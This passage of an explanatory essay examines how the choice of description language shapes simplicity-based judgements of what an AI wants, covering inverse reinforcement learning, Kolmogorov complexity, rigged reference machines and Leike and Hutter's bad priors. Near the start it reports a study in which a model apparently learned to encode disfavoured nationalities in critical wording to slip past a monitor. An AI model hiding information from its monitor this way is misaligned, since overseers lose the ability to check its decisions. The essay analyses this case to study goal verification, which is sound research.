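# How the choice of description language affects simplicity-based judgements of what an AI wants

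## How simplicity is used to decide what a system wants

A goal ascription is a claim about what a system wants, made to explain its behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims about language models and the software agents that run on them. Many different goals can usually fit the same behaviour, and one popular approach is to choose the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest description. But a goal can have a short description in one language and a long one in another, so the choice of language can affect which goal counts as simplest. People disagree about how large this effect is and whether any one language is better justified than the others.

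This matters most to a verifier, the person or body that judges what a system wants, such as a safety team at an AI company or an outside auditor. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can separate strategic deception from simpler behaviour without making claims about a model's beliefs and goals, which are difficult to establish and may even be underdetermined. In one of their cases, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on them. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to hide information from the monitor, or it may only have picked up a reflex. Smith and colleagues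 think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but that it would take further investigation to tell.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a goal square. In one set of 100 runs, they left a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the steps that took it off the best route went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which suggests that the agent wants to reach the goal square and is bad at ignoring keys. The same percentages also fit the description that it wants the goal square a lot and the key a little.

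### Interpretationism

Interpretationism is the view that the best overall interpretation of a system determines what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, name Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as its prominent defenders. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The system's internal workings have no direct bearing on its beliefs and desires.

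Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines belief and desire in terms of each other, both as dispositions to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An interpreter can therefore attribute different desires and still fit the same behavior by changing the beliefs as well. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may want to stay dry and expect rain, or he may want to look respectable and expect none.

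Language models allow even more interpretations. Their answers can change sharply after a slight change in the prompt, which makes it hard to see them as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two ways to address this. Each session might produce a new agent with its own desires, so that the instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or the model might have a single lasting goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, and write things that differ from what it believes. A verifier could fit either of these very different accounts to a large set of transcripts. To identify the best interpretation, an interpretationist therefore needs some criterion besides fit to behaviour.

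### Why any goal fits any behaviour

In machine learning, the formal version of this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out the reward function behind a record of behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents a goal. Early methods assumed that the agent acts optimally. Later ones assume that it is noisily rational, choosing better actions more often than worse ones but making random errors. People's errors are systematic, however. They procrastinate, and they fear losses more than they value gains. A method that allows only for random errors will wrongly count these systematic ones as preferences.

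Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of rationality to see what would remain. Their setting has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how actions lead from one state to the next. The definitions are short:

- A policy π says which action the agent takes in each state. It is a complete description of the agent's behaviour.
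- A reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy. All the agent's skill, biases and errors sit in the planner.
- A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, that is, if this planner with this reward function would behave exactly as the agent does.

The two readings of the grid agent are two such pairs. One attributes the agent's behaviour involving the key to a weakness in the planner, and the other attributes it to the reward function.

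Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes them compatible. To prove this, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. For example, nothing in the grid agent's behaviour can refute the claim that it wants to bump into walls, because a planner that outputs the agent's actual walk for every reward function also outputs that walk for one that rewards bumping into walls.

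More observation, in any number of environments, cannot settle how to divide an agent's behaviour between planner and reward, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. This makes the problem worse than two that specialists already knew about. The first is that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preferences is unchanged too. The second is that a single environment may not reveal all of an optimal agent's preferences, which an observer can fix by watching the agent in enough other environments.

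Regret is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows when the true reward function is unknown, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret. A machine that relied only on a compatible pair to serve a person could therefore do about that badly.

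Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial, and a reader may reasonably object that a planner that ignores its input is too contrived to describe anyone. The theorem does not include prior probabilities for the planners, meaning how probable each one was before any behaviour was observed. These are needed to calculate how probable a behaviour is given a reward function, because the calculation sums over all the planners that might have been at work, weighting each by its prior. Anyone who dismisses the contrived planner is using such weights, whether or not they have written them down.

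### Occam's razor in bits

The usual proposal is to set the weights by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) contrasts Occam's advice to discard all but the simplest theory with Epicurus's older advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method that combines the two by keeping every hypothesis that a computer can express and giving the simpler ones more weight.

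The theory of computation has a definition of simplicity. A program is a finite string of bits (zeros and ones) that a machine reads and carries out. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer if given the right program. Choosing one such machine as the reference machine, U, is the same as choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print a description of x and stop.

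A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. There are too few short programs to produce every long string. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) shows that more than three quarters of all strings of any given length cannot be shortened by more than two bits. A planner-reward pair also has a complexity, if some program can write it out.

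The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis h a starting weight of 2^(−K(h)), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. If someone filled the machine's input tape by tossing a coin, a particular 10-bit program would have a 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance of coming up. To behave like probabilities, the weights must add up to no more than one, and they would exceed one if any string could count as a program. Bédard therefore requires programs to mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to exactly one. The total never exceeds one for any such set, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

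Now compare two hypotheses, where the second needs n more bits than the first. The ratio of their weights is

2^(−K) / 2^(−(K + n)) = 2^n,

so the prior odds are 2^n to 1 in favour of the shorter. Ten bits give odds of about a thousand to one, and twenty bits about a million to one. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, so small differences in wording have large effects on this scale.

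The prior also settles judgements about goals. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. Two compatible pairs both predict the observed behaviour exactly, so that ratio is one and the odds do not change. If the pair with the distractible planner is ten bits longer than the pair with a small reward for the key, a verifier who trusts the simplicity prior should put the odds that the agent wants the key at about a thousand to one.

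### What changes when the machine changes

All of these numbers carry a silent reference to U. The main reason why people have felt able to leave it silent is the invariance theorem, which says that changing the reference machine changes complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. More exactly, for any two reference machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every object x,

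K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof puts an interpreter for V in front of the program. Since U is universal, some string s makes U run whatever follows it as V would. If q is the shortest program for x on V, then s followed by q is a program for x on U, and its length is the length of s plus K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that, so c is the length of s, which does not depend on x. Swapping U and V gives the inequality in the other direction, with the length of another interpreter as its constant.

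A fixed number of bits can be ignored when studying how complexity grows as strings get longer, but it can matter to a verifier comparing two goals. Let a be the number of bits needed to translate in one direction and b the number needed in the other. In the move between machines, one goal's description may get up to a bits shorter while its rival's gets up to b bits longer, so the gap between them can shift by as much as a + b. Suppose a goal leads by 30 bits on V, which means odds of about a billion to one. The theorem guarantees that it still leads on U only if a + b is below 30. Thirty bits is less than four characters of text, and an interpreter for any everyday programming language is far longer. The goal may well keep its lead anyway, but the theorem would not be the reason.

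The theorem gives a constant for each pair of machines, but there is no upper limit on the constant across all pairs. Bédard's version of the proof shows why. It numbers all the machines in a list, and the interpreter is the number of the machine to imitate, written so that its end is recognisable. This takes twice the number's own length plus one bit, so machines further down the list, which have longer numbers, need longer interpreters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge in passing that somebody could design a language in which a favoured planner-reward pair has the one-bit description "0", and that what makes a language reasonable is "a long-standing open problem".

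The definition also can't be applied directly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Bédard gives an argument related to Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that seems to describe that number in nineteen. Suppose that some program did compute K. Another program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number B. This second program consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the number B, which takes only about 2 log B bits to write. If the instructions take 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the second program is roughly 1,023 bits long. But it would print a string that supposedly has no program of 2,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

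A verifier who finds a program for a goal has shown that the goal's complexity is no greater than that program's length, but a shorter program may always turn up later. People who want a definite number therefore work with restricted languages. They might write reward functions only as combinations of a few dozen listed features, or allow only planners from a menu of known biases, and then search for the shortest description that the vocabulary permits. Rathmanner and Hutter list several similar practical substitutes, among them the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest total encoding of itself and the data. The invariance theorem no longer applies under such restrictions, because its proof needs a language in which one can write an interpreter for any other, and a list of features is not such a language. The complexity of a goal can differ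 by any amount between two restricted vocabularies, and one of them may be unable to express the goal at all.

The grid agent shows how this could happen. If a verifier's vocabulary has a ready-made term for distraction, the reading on which the agent wants only the goal square is simple to state. If the vocabulary instead has a ready-made term for collecting things, the reading on which the agent also wants the key may be simpler, even though the agent has taken the same steps. Someone who thinks that the agent has a definite goal somewhere in its workings can say that at least one of these vocabularies leads to a wrong guess. An interpretationist who counts simplicity among the things that make an interpretation best cannot say this so easily, because on that view a new language could change what the agent wants without any change in the agent. On either view, a verifier who concludes that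 the agent wants the key has to be able to say whether that conclusion is due to the agent or to the choice of language.

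## The view that a choice of language can produce any verdict

The most sceptical view is that no verifier can tell what an AI wants by finding the simplest goal that fits its behaviour. For any behaviour and any goal, the sceptic argues, there is a description language in which that goal is the simplest one compatible with the behaviour. The verifier's answer would then reflect little more than the choice of language. The premises of this argument come from researchers in algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of description lengths, most of whom do not draw the sceptic's conclusion.

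### The rigged machine

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a very simple example. Start with a reference machine that most people would find natural, U_nice, and toss a coin a million times to get a string s of a million random bits. Almost certainly no short program makes U_nice print s, so the chance that U_nice prints s on random input is about 2^(−1,000,000). Now define a second machine, U_bad, by two rules:

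- If the input is the single bit 0, U_bad prints s.
- If the input is a 1 followed by a program y, U_bad does whatever U_nice does with y.

U_bad is universal, because any program for U_nice will run on U_bad if a 1 is put in front of it. But on U_bad the string s has a complexity of one bit, so random input produces it at least half the time. Every other string is exactly one bit more complex than it was on U_nice. Müller thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly a better answer than one half, but he points out that the theory treats all universal machines as equals and offers no obvious way to choose between the two.

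Replacing s with a planner-reward pair produces the kind of language that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, where the whole description of a favoured pair is "0". Suppose somebody wants to show that the grid agent likes bumping into walls, and combines a reward for doing so with the planner that outputs the agent's actual walk whatever the reward. A rival pair that needed 500 bits on U_nice needs 501 on the rigged machine, so the prior odds are 2^500 to 1 in favour of the walls, and the agent's behaviour cannot change them. Reserving more short programs for the favoured pair gives it a larger share of the total weight. If 0, 10 and 110 all produce the pair, and the prefix 111 runs the rest of the program on U_nice, the pair gets at least seven eighths of the weight.

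The argument can be made more generally, without a special machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) observes that any set of starting probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. Kraft's inequality guarantees that there is a code in which a hypothesis with probability ν has a description of about log₂(1/ν) bits, so the most probable hypotheses have the shortest descriptions. Suppose an auditor has a hunch that the grid agent wants the key, and gives that reading a probability of 1/2 and the distraction reading a probability of 1/1,024. The matching code gives the first reading 1 bit and the second 10 bits. The auditor can then say that wanting the key is nine bits simpler, which is true in that code but only restates the hunch.

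Requiring the language to be universal does not help much. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result that, for any fixed length, universal priors can distribute their weight over sequences of that length in any way. Every record that a verifier examines has a fixed length, so the result applies to it. They conclude that simplicity, measured this way, appears to be "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have". They are not sceptical about learning, however, and propose replacing absolute simplicity with accessibility, which is how short a description is for someone who already has certain information.

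### How large a lead has to be

The invariance theorem limits how far a change of machine can shift the gap between two goals, and Müller's notation makes the limit exact. He writes K_U(V) for the length of the shortest string that makes U behave like V from then on, which is the translation cost from V to U. Let g and h be two compatible planner-reward pairs, and suppose that g leads by D bits on machine V, so that K_V(h) − K_V(g) = D. By the theorem, applied once in each direction,

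K_U(g) ≤ K_V(g) + K_U(V)

K_U(h) ≥ K_V(h) − K_V(U).

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_U(h) − K_U(g) ≥ D − [K_U(V) + K_V(U)].

So g is certain to keep its lead on U if D is greater than the sum of the two translation costs.

The rigged machine shows that a much weaker condition would not work for all machines. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice. U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, for the string s plus a small fixed number of bits for the two rules. On U_nice, a 500-bit pair is about 999,500 bits shorter than s. On U_bad, s is 500 bits shorter than the pair. The gap therefore changes by a million bits between the machines, which is nearly the total number of bits they need to imitate each other.

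It also follows that rigging a language takes about as many bits as describing the favoured pair. If a pair takes 300 bits to describe on U_nice, a program of roughly 300 bits plus the two rules lets U_nice imitate a machine that ranks the pair first. A verifier who refuses any language that takes more than 1,000 bits to imitate on U_nice will therefore reject one rigged for the million-bit string, but accept one rigged for a 300-bit goal.

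*Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the usual defence of leaving the machine unspecified. Researchers in this field regard the choice as largely insignificant because their theorems hold for every universal machine. But someone who accepted only results that hold for every machine would never call one goal simpler than another, because whichever of two planner-reward pairs is put in the place of s ranks higher on the resulting machine.

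### The green exit

The sceptic can make the case without a million random bits or anybody's bad intentions. In an invented example, an agent runs through a series of mazes and always reaches the exit, which is always green and always on the left. The agent could want to reach the green exit or the exit on the left. Both readings use the same planner, and their reward functions differ by only one word, so the comparison depends only on the lengths of "green" and "left" in the chosen language.

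Two verifiers measure these lengths in different vocabularies, each with sixteen basic tokens, so each token takes 4 bits. The first verifier's vocabulary comes from image-recognition software and has convenient terms for colours, so "green" takes two tokens, or 8 bits. It has no term for sides, so "left" must be written as a comparison of coordinates, which takes five tokens, or 20 bits. The second verifier's vocabulary comes from navigation software, and in it "left" takes 8 bits and "green" takes 20.

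| | "green" | "left" | Odds from the simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vocabulary | 8 bits | 20 bits | 4,096 to 1 for green |
| Position vocabulary | 20 bits | 8 bits | 4,096 to 1 for left |

The difference is 12 bits in each case, which is a factor of 2^12, or 4,096. Both verifiers saw the same runs and applied the same rule, yet each is almost certain of something the other thinks almost impossible. This can happen because the lead did not meet the survival condition. Going from the first vocabulary to the second adds 12 bits to "green", and going back adds 12 bits to "left", for a total of 24. A lead of 25 bits would have survived the change, but the actual lead was only 12.

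The verifiers could settle this dispute by moving the green exit to the right and watching where the agent goes. Until then, their confidence comes entirely from their vocabularies. The two would give opposite advice to a company deciding whether to use the agent in a building with red exits.

### Agents with bad priors

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter gave the most detailed account of the damage a badly chosen machine can do. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a universal prior over all environments that a computer could simulate and updates this by Bayes' rule. It always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, discounted so that later rewards count for less. No computer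 can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a model of perfect learning and planning.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI's prior as "not an arbitrary choice", since algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. It also describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Those first principles may well justify halving the weight for each extra bit, but they don't determine which machine to count the bits on. The average that AIXI maximises is also weighted using the same machine as AIXI's prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) asked what happens when that machine is a bad one in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

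The main tool is a short lemma about universal mixtures. A universal mixture is an agent's overall prediction, which averages the predictions of all environments using their prior weights. If you scale any universal mixture down to a small fraction of its weight and give the rest to a single environment of your choice, the result is still a universal mixture, because every environment still has some weight. A prior can therefore be universal and assign nearly all of its weight to one arbitrary environment.

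#### The indifference prior

The first theorem concerns an agent that cares only about the first m steps and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, at each step. Leike and Hutter define a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. The machine swaps 0 and 1 in the agent's action when that step's bit is 1, and otherwise leaves the action unchanged, before passing it to the rest of the program.

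Suppose m is 3. If the agent chooses the actions 101 and the extra bits are 011, the environment receives 110. If the agent had chosen 000, the extra bits 110 would have produced the same result. Whatever the agent chooses, each of the eight possible sequences reaches the environment under exactly one setting of the extra bits, and the prior gives all eight settings equal weight. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does. Every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

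#### The dogmatic prior

The second theorem makes AIXI follow any policy that somebody chooses, provided that a computer can carry the policy out. Call the policy π. Leike and Hutter begin with an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 at every step from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then choose a small threshold ε and form a new mixture,

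ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

By the lemma, ξ′ is universal. By the theorem, if the agent has followed π so far and π's expected reward under ξ is still above ε, then the only optimal action under ξ′ is π's next action.

The proof compares the agent's expected reward if it obeys π with its expected reward if it departs from π. If ε = 1/128, the weights of ν and ξ are in the ratio 128 to 1, so the agent assigns a probability of 128/129 to ν, the hell environment, and 1/129 to ξ. If the agent obeys π, it gets the same reward in ν and ξ, which by assumption is more than 1/128 of the maximum. If it departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most the full reward of 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most 1/129. The agent obeys π because 1/129 is less than 1/128.

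While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations and rewards, so experience does not change these probabilities. The agent can find out whether hell exists only by departing from π, and under its prior, departing has a very low expected reward.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, well above any small threshold, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior keeps getting two thirds of its predictions wrong. Random guessing would earn an average of 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception, because later punishment has no influence on it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes another exception for classes of environment in which an agent can always recover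 from its mistakes, provided that its prior covers only such environments. Researchers still treat the general problem as open. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI with a badly chosen universal prior need not come to act optimally.

Two corollaries follow. For any computable policy, there is a universal mixture that makes AIXI get almost exactly the reward that policy would get, in every environment. The dogma only has to last for the early steps, because discounting makes later ones count for very little. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal one under some universal mixture.

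#### Intelligence scores

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence built on the same prior. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the discounted reward that π can expect in environment ν, w_ν is the prior weight of ν, and the sum is over all environments. The score lies between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine.

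If AIXI and the measure that scores it use different machines, AIXI can score about as low as possible. Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can come as close as one likes to any achievable score, including the lowest, since a computer can store a table of actions for the first few thousand steps and ignore the rest. They pick a computable policy with nearly the lowest score and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy, which makes AIXI score nearly the lowest too.

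Rigging the measure is even easier than rigging the agent. One can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI would take, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. If this environment gets a weight of 1 − ε, the new measure is still universal, but AIXI scores at most ε on it, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε. Similarly, any computable policy gets nearly the top score on some measure. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that does nothing.

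Leike and Hutter also tested a standard that uses no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. For any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment that leads the agent to a situation where their actions differ, then rewards the first policy forever and the second never. Neither policy can therefore do at least as well as the other in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem gives a similar result for goals, because it shows that every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. In both cases only the weights can favour one candidate over another, and the choice of machine determines the weights.

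#### What the bad machines cost

A natural precaution would be to allow only machines that short programs can translate to and from some trusted machine U. Leike and Hutter list upper limits on the lengths of these programs for the machines in their proofs, and Leike's thesis adds a third case, the Gödel prior. This prior targets a computable approximation to AIXI that acts only on policies whose value it can prove. The prior blocks all the useful proofs, so the agent never acts.

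| Prior | Bits for U to imitate the bad machine | Bits for the bad machine to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(rules of arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself, and K(π) is the complexity of the policy that the dogmatic prior enforces. For a threshold of 1/128, −log₂ ε is 7. The dogmatic machine can therefore do everything the trusted machine does if each program starts with seven extra bits, one fewer than a character of ordinary text takes. This count fits the proof in Leike's thesis, which uses a weight of ε for the good mixture and 1 − ε for the hell environments. The 2015 proof uses ε/2 for the good mixture, which would require eight extra bits.

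The translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. "Do nothing" and 1/128 both have very short descriptions. A limit on translation length would exclude Müller's machine with its million random bits, but it would have to be very strict to exclude a machine that makes AIXI do nothing forever. Leike and Hutter's more general objection is that anyone who demands short translations has to specify to and from which machine, so the demand only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

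### From environments to goals

Leike and Hutter's theorems about AIXI do not by themselves prove anything about verdicts on goals, which is what the sceptic needs. The theorems concern an agent that has to act and has a prior over environments, whereas a verifier watches and has a prior over planner-reward pairs. The dogmatic agent behaves badly because it expects to be punished if it tries anything new, but a verifier faces no such punishment for considering another goal. A bad prior also need not limit what the verifier gets to see.

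The lemma about mixtures does carry over, since it concerns priors in general. Any simplicity prior over planner-reward pairs can be scaled down to 1/128 of its size, with the remaining 127/128 given to a favourite pair. Every other pair keeps some weight, and no pair's code is more than seven bits longer than under the old prior. Before anyone observes any behaviour, the odds are at least 127 to 1 for the favourite against all the other pairs combined.

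The data also fails to correct a verifier's prior, for a slightly different reason. The dogmatic agent learns nothing about hell because the two environments are identical as long as it follows π. A verifier can't learn which of two compatible pairs is right because both fit everything the agent does. The agent could find out the truth by departing from π once, and Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, that explores enough for its results to approach the best possible ones on average, whatever the machine. They have reservations about it, since it has to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. But exploration cannot help a verifier choose between two pairs that produce the same policy. The two readings of the green exit are easier to tell apart, because they differ on what would happen if the exit moved.

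A verifier with a badly chosen language may predict everything an agent does and still be wrong about what it wants. Leike and Hutter point out that even an agent with a dogmatic prior learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose inferring goals from behaviour by Bayes' rule, with a universal prior as one option. They say that the bias of such a prior "quickly vanishes with evidence", but they are referring to predictions of what a system will do next.

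The corollary about computable policies also applies directly to goals. Suppose an interpreter tries to rule out contrived planners by requiring an agent to be perfectly rational, with beliefs that start from a universal prior and reward as its only aim. Leike and Hutter's result means that this requirement excludes no behaviour if the agent has a finite lifetime. An agent that sits still for its entire life is rational if it started out nearly certain that any movement leads to hell. As in the umbrella problem, a change in the beliefs makes room for a different desire. Because these beliefs come from a universal prior, the interpreter can reject them as unreasonable only by calling some reference machine unreasonable.

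### Spotting a rigged language

The obvious reply is that these machines are plainly rigged. Müller says that U_bad seems quite unnatural, and Leike and Hutter say that people should consider the machines they themselves construct unnatural. The machine behind the indifference prior has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. The theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer than the designer assumed. A verifier would convince nobody by publishing a vocabulary with a one-bit word for "wants to bump into walls, and plans by copying this particular walk".

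Rathmanner and Hutter suggest a way to make this reply more precise. A universal machine takes the code of an ordinary machine and imitates it, so two universal machines that use the same codes do the same thing. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and they think it is easier to argue that an encoding scheme is natural than that a machine is. On this view, the problem with U_bad is that it assigns its shortest code to a machine that can only print s. They say this by no means solves the problem, but it gives an auditor an encoding scheme to inspect.

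Against a dishonest verifier the reply is a good one. A code book with a million-bit constant in it is easy to notice, and so is one with a special entry for the conclusion. The sceptic can answer that the ability to notice such things is itself a preference for some languages over others, and that nobody has said where it comes from. Ebtekar and colleagues have an example that makes this hard to dismiss. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and an observer has seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two candidates fit:

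f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder. They disagree about 0, which f₁ takes to 0 and f₂ takes to 9. Nearly everyone prefers f₁. One could say that f₁ belongs to a small family, the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and that a small family is less likely to fit by luck. But f₂ belongs to a family of 361 functions as well, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

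Ebtekar and colleagues obviously built the second family around f₂, which makes it look like cheating. They ask what, apart from knowing how they built it, makes this family feel tailored and the other not. Formally, the two have equal standing. Someone who wrote every function as a departure from x³ − 4x² would write f₂ as −6x + 9 and would need a cubic to write f₁. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" is the best-known example of the same kind. A general rule favouring low powers of x doesn't justify the distinction either, because it fails badly on functions that people find just as simple, such as the one that takes every number below 10 to 0 and every other number to 10.

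Attempts to state the intuition as a rule have so far still relied on intuition. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable language as one in which certain basic operations on planner-reward pairs add at most c bits, but they leave the reader to choose a c that feels low enough.

The sceptic's second answer does not depend on doubting intuition. Even if everybody could recognise rigged languages and agreed never to use them, the remaining languages would still differ from one another. In the green-exit example, neither verifier did anything wrong, and an auditor would find that both vocabularies were ordinary lists of useful words.

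In a published study by Orseau and colleagues, an innocent choice of vocabulary shapes the verdicts. They wanted to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device that merely reacts to its inputs. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons of different colours. Their list of possible goals has four equally weighted entries, one for each balloon. Their list of possible devices has about 10^14 entries, one for every way of choosing a move based on the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. A triangle that follows the walls fits the description of a device very well, but it cannot be classified as an agent that likes walls, because no goal on the list mentions walls. The balloons also have fixed positions, so "wants the green balloon" and "wants to be in that cell" describe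 the same behaviour in this grid, and the experimenters happen to describe it by colour.

They used a short list because they needed one to do the calculation, and they say openly that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge. But one of their suggestions is what a sceptic would predict. They consider a prior for devices that penalises long computations, but note that the penalty might be so large that everything looks like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting every bit of a goal's description twice. A 20-bit goal would then count as 40 bits, which would lower its prior weight by a further factor of about a million. This adjustment is reasonable if one already knows that some things are not agents, but it means that the way of counting bits was chosen to fit a verdict already reached.

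In close cases, a small change of language can change the verdict. Orseau and colleagues take up Dennett's example of the thermostat, which one can describe as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so whether the thermostat counts as wanting anything could depend on whether the language has a slightly shorter word for "keep". A change of language is unlikely to reverse the verdict on a falling stone unless it was designed to, because anyone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still needs Newton's laws to explain why it follows a parabola.

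The sceptic's two arguments therefore differ in which verdicts they can reverse. The rigged machine can reverse any verdict, but only in a language that most people would refuse to use. Innocent vocabularies, which people do use, can reverse a verdict only if the lead is smaller than the differences between them. Those differences could be a few bits or a few thousand, and only measurement can settle which.

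## The view that enough evidence makes the choice harmless

Most people who work with universal priors think that differences between languages matter only while evidence is scarce. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short record of observations and any continuation of it, some reference machine predicts that continuation. But they argue that as the record grows, the predictions stop depending on the machine. They also suggest making the record long from the start by putting everything already known, up to the whole of science, before the new observations. On this view, a verifier worried about the choice of language should collect more data.

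Good theorems support this view, but they are about predicting what comes next. A verifier also wants to know which goal produces the behaviour, and the theorems help with that only if the rival goals predict different behaviour.

### The bound on errors

The theorems concern a predictor that reads bits one at a time and gives a probability for each bit before reading it. The bits can encode anything, including a log of an agent's actions. Solomonoff's predictor is a universal mixture, the same kind of weighted average that AIXI uses.

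Suppose some hypothesis μ predicts every bit of the actual sequence with certainty. Its prior weight is 2^(−K(μ)), and the other hypotheses in the average can only add to its contribution, so Solomonoff's predictor gives the first n bits a joint probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), however large n is. This joint probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each correct bit in turn. Each time it gave a correct bit a probability of one half or less, the product fell by at least half, so this can happen at most K(μ) times. If μ has a 100-bit program, there are at most 100 bits in an infinite sequence on which the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

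Rathmanner and Hutter also give Solomonoff's bound for sequences with some randomness. The expected squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, summed over all time steps, is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. This sum can only be finite if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

Changing the machine changes K(μ), and therefore the number of errors that the bound allows. If μ takes 40 more bits to describe on the new machine, the predictor may make up to 40 more bad guesses. Even Müller's rigged machine adds at most one bad guess, because the first observed bit that differs from the string it is rigged to favour rules that string out and leaves the remaining weights in the same proportions as on the natural machine.

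### Convergence and its conditions

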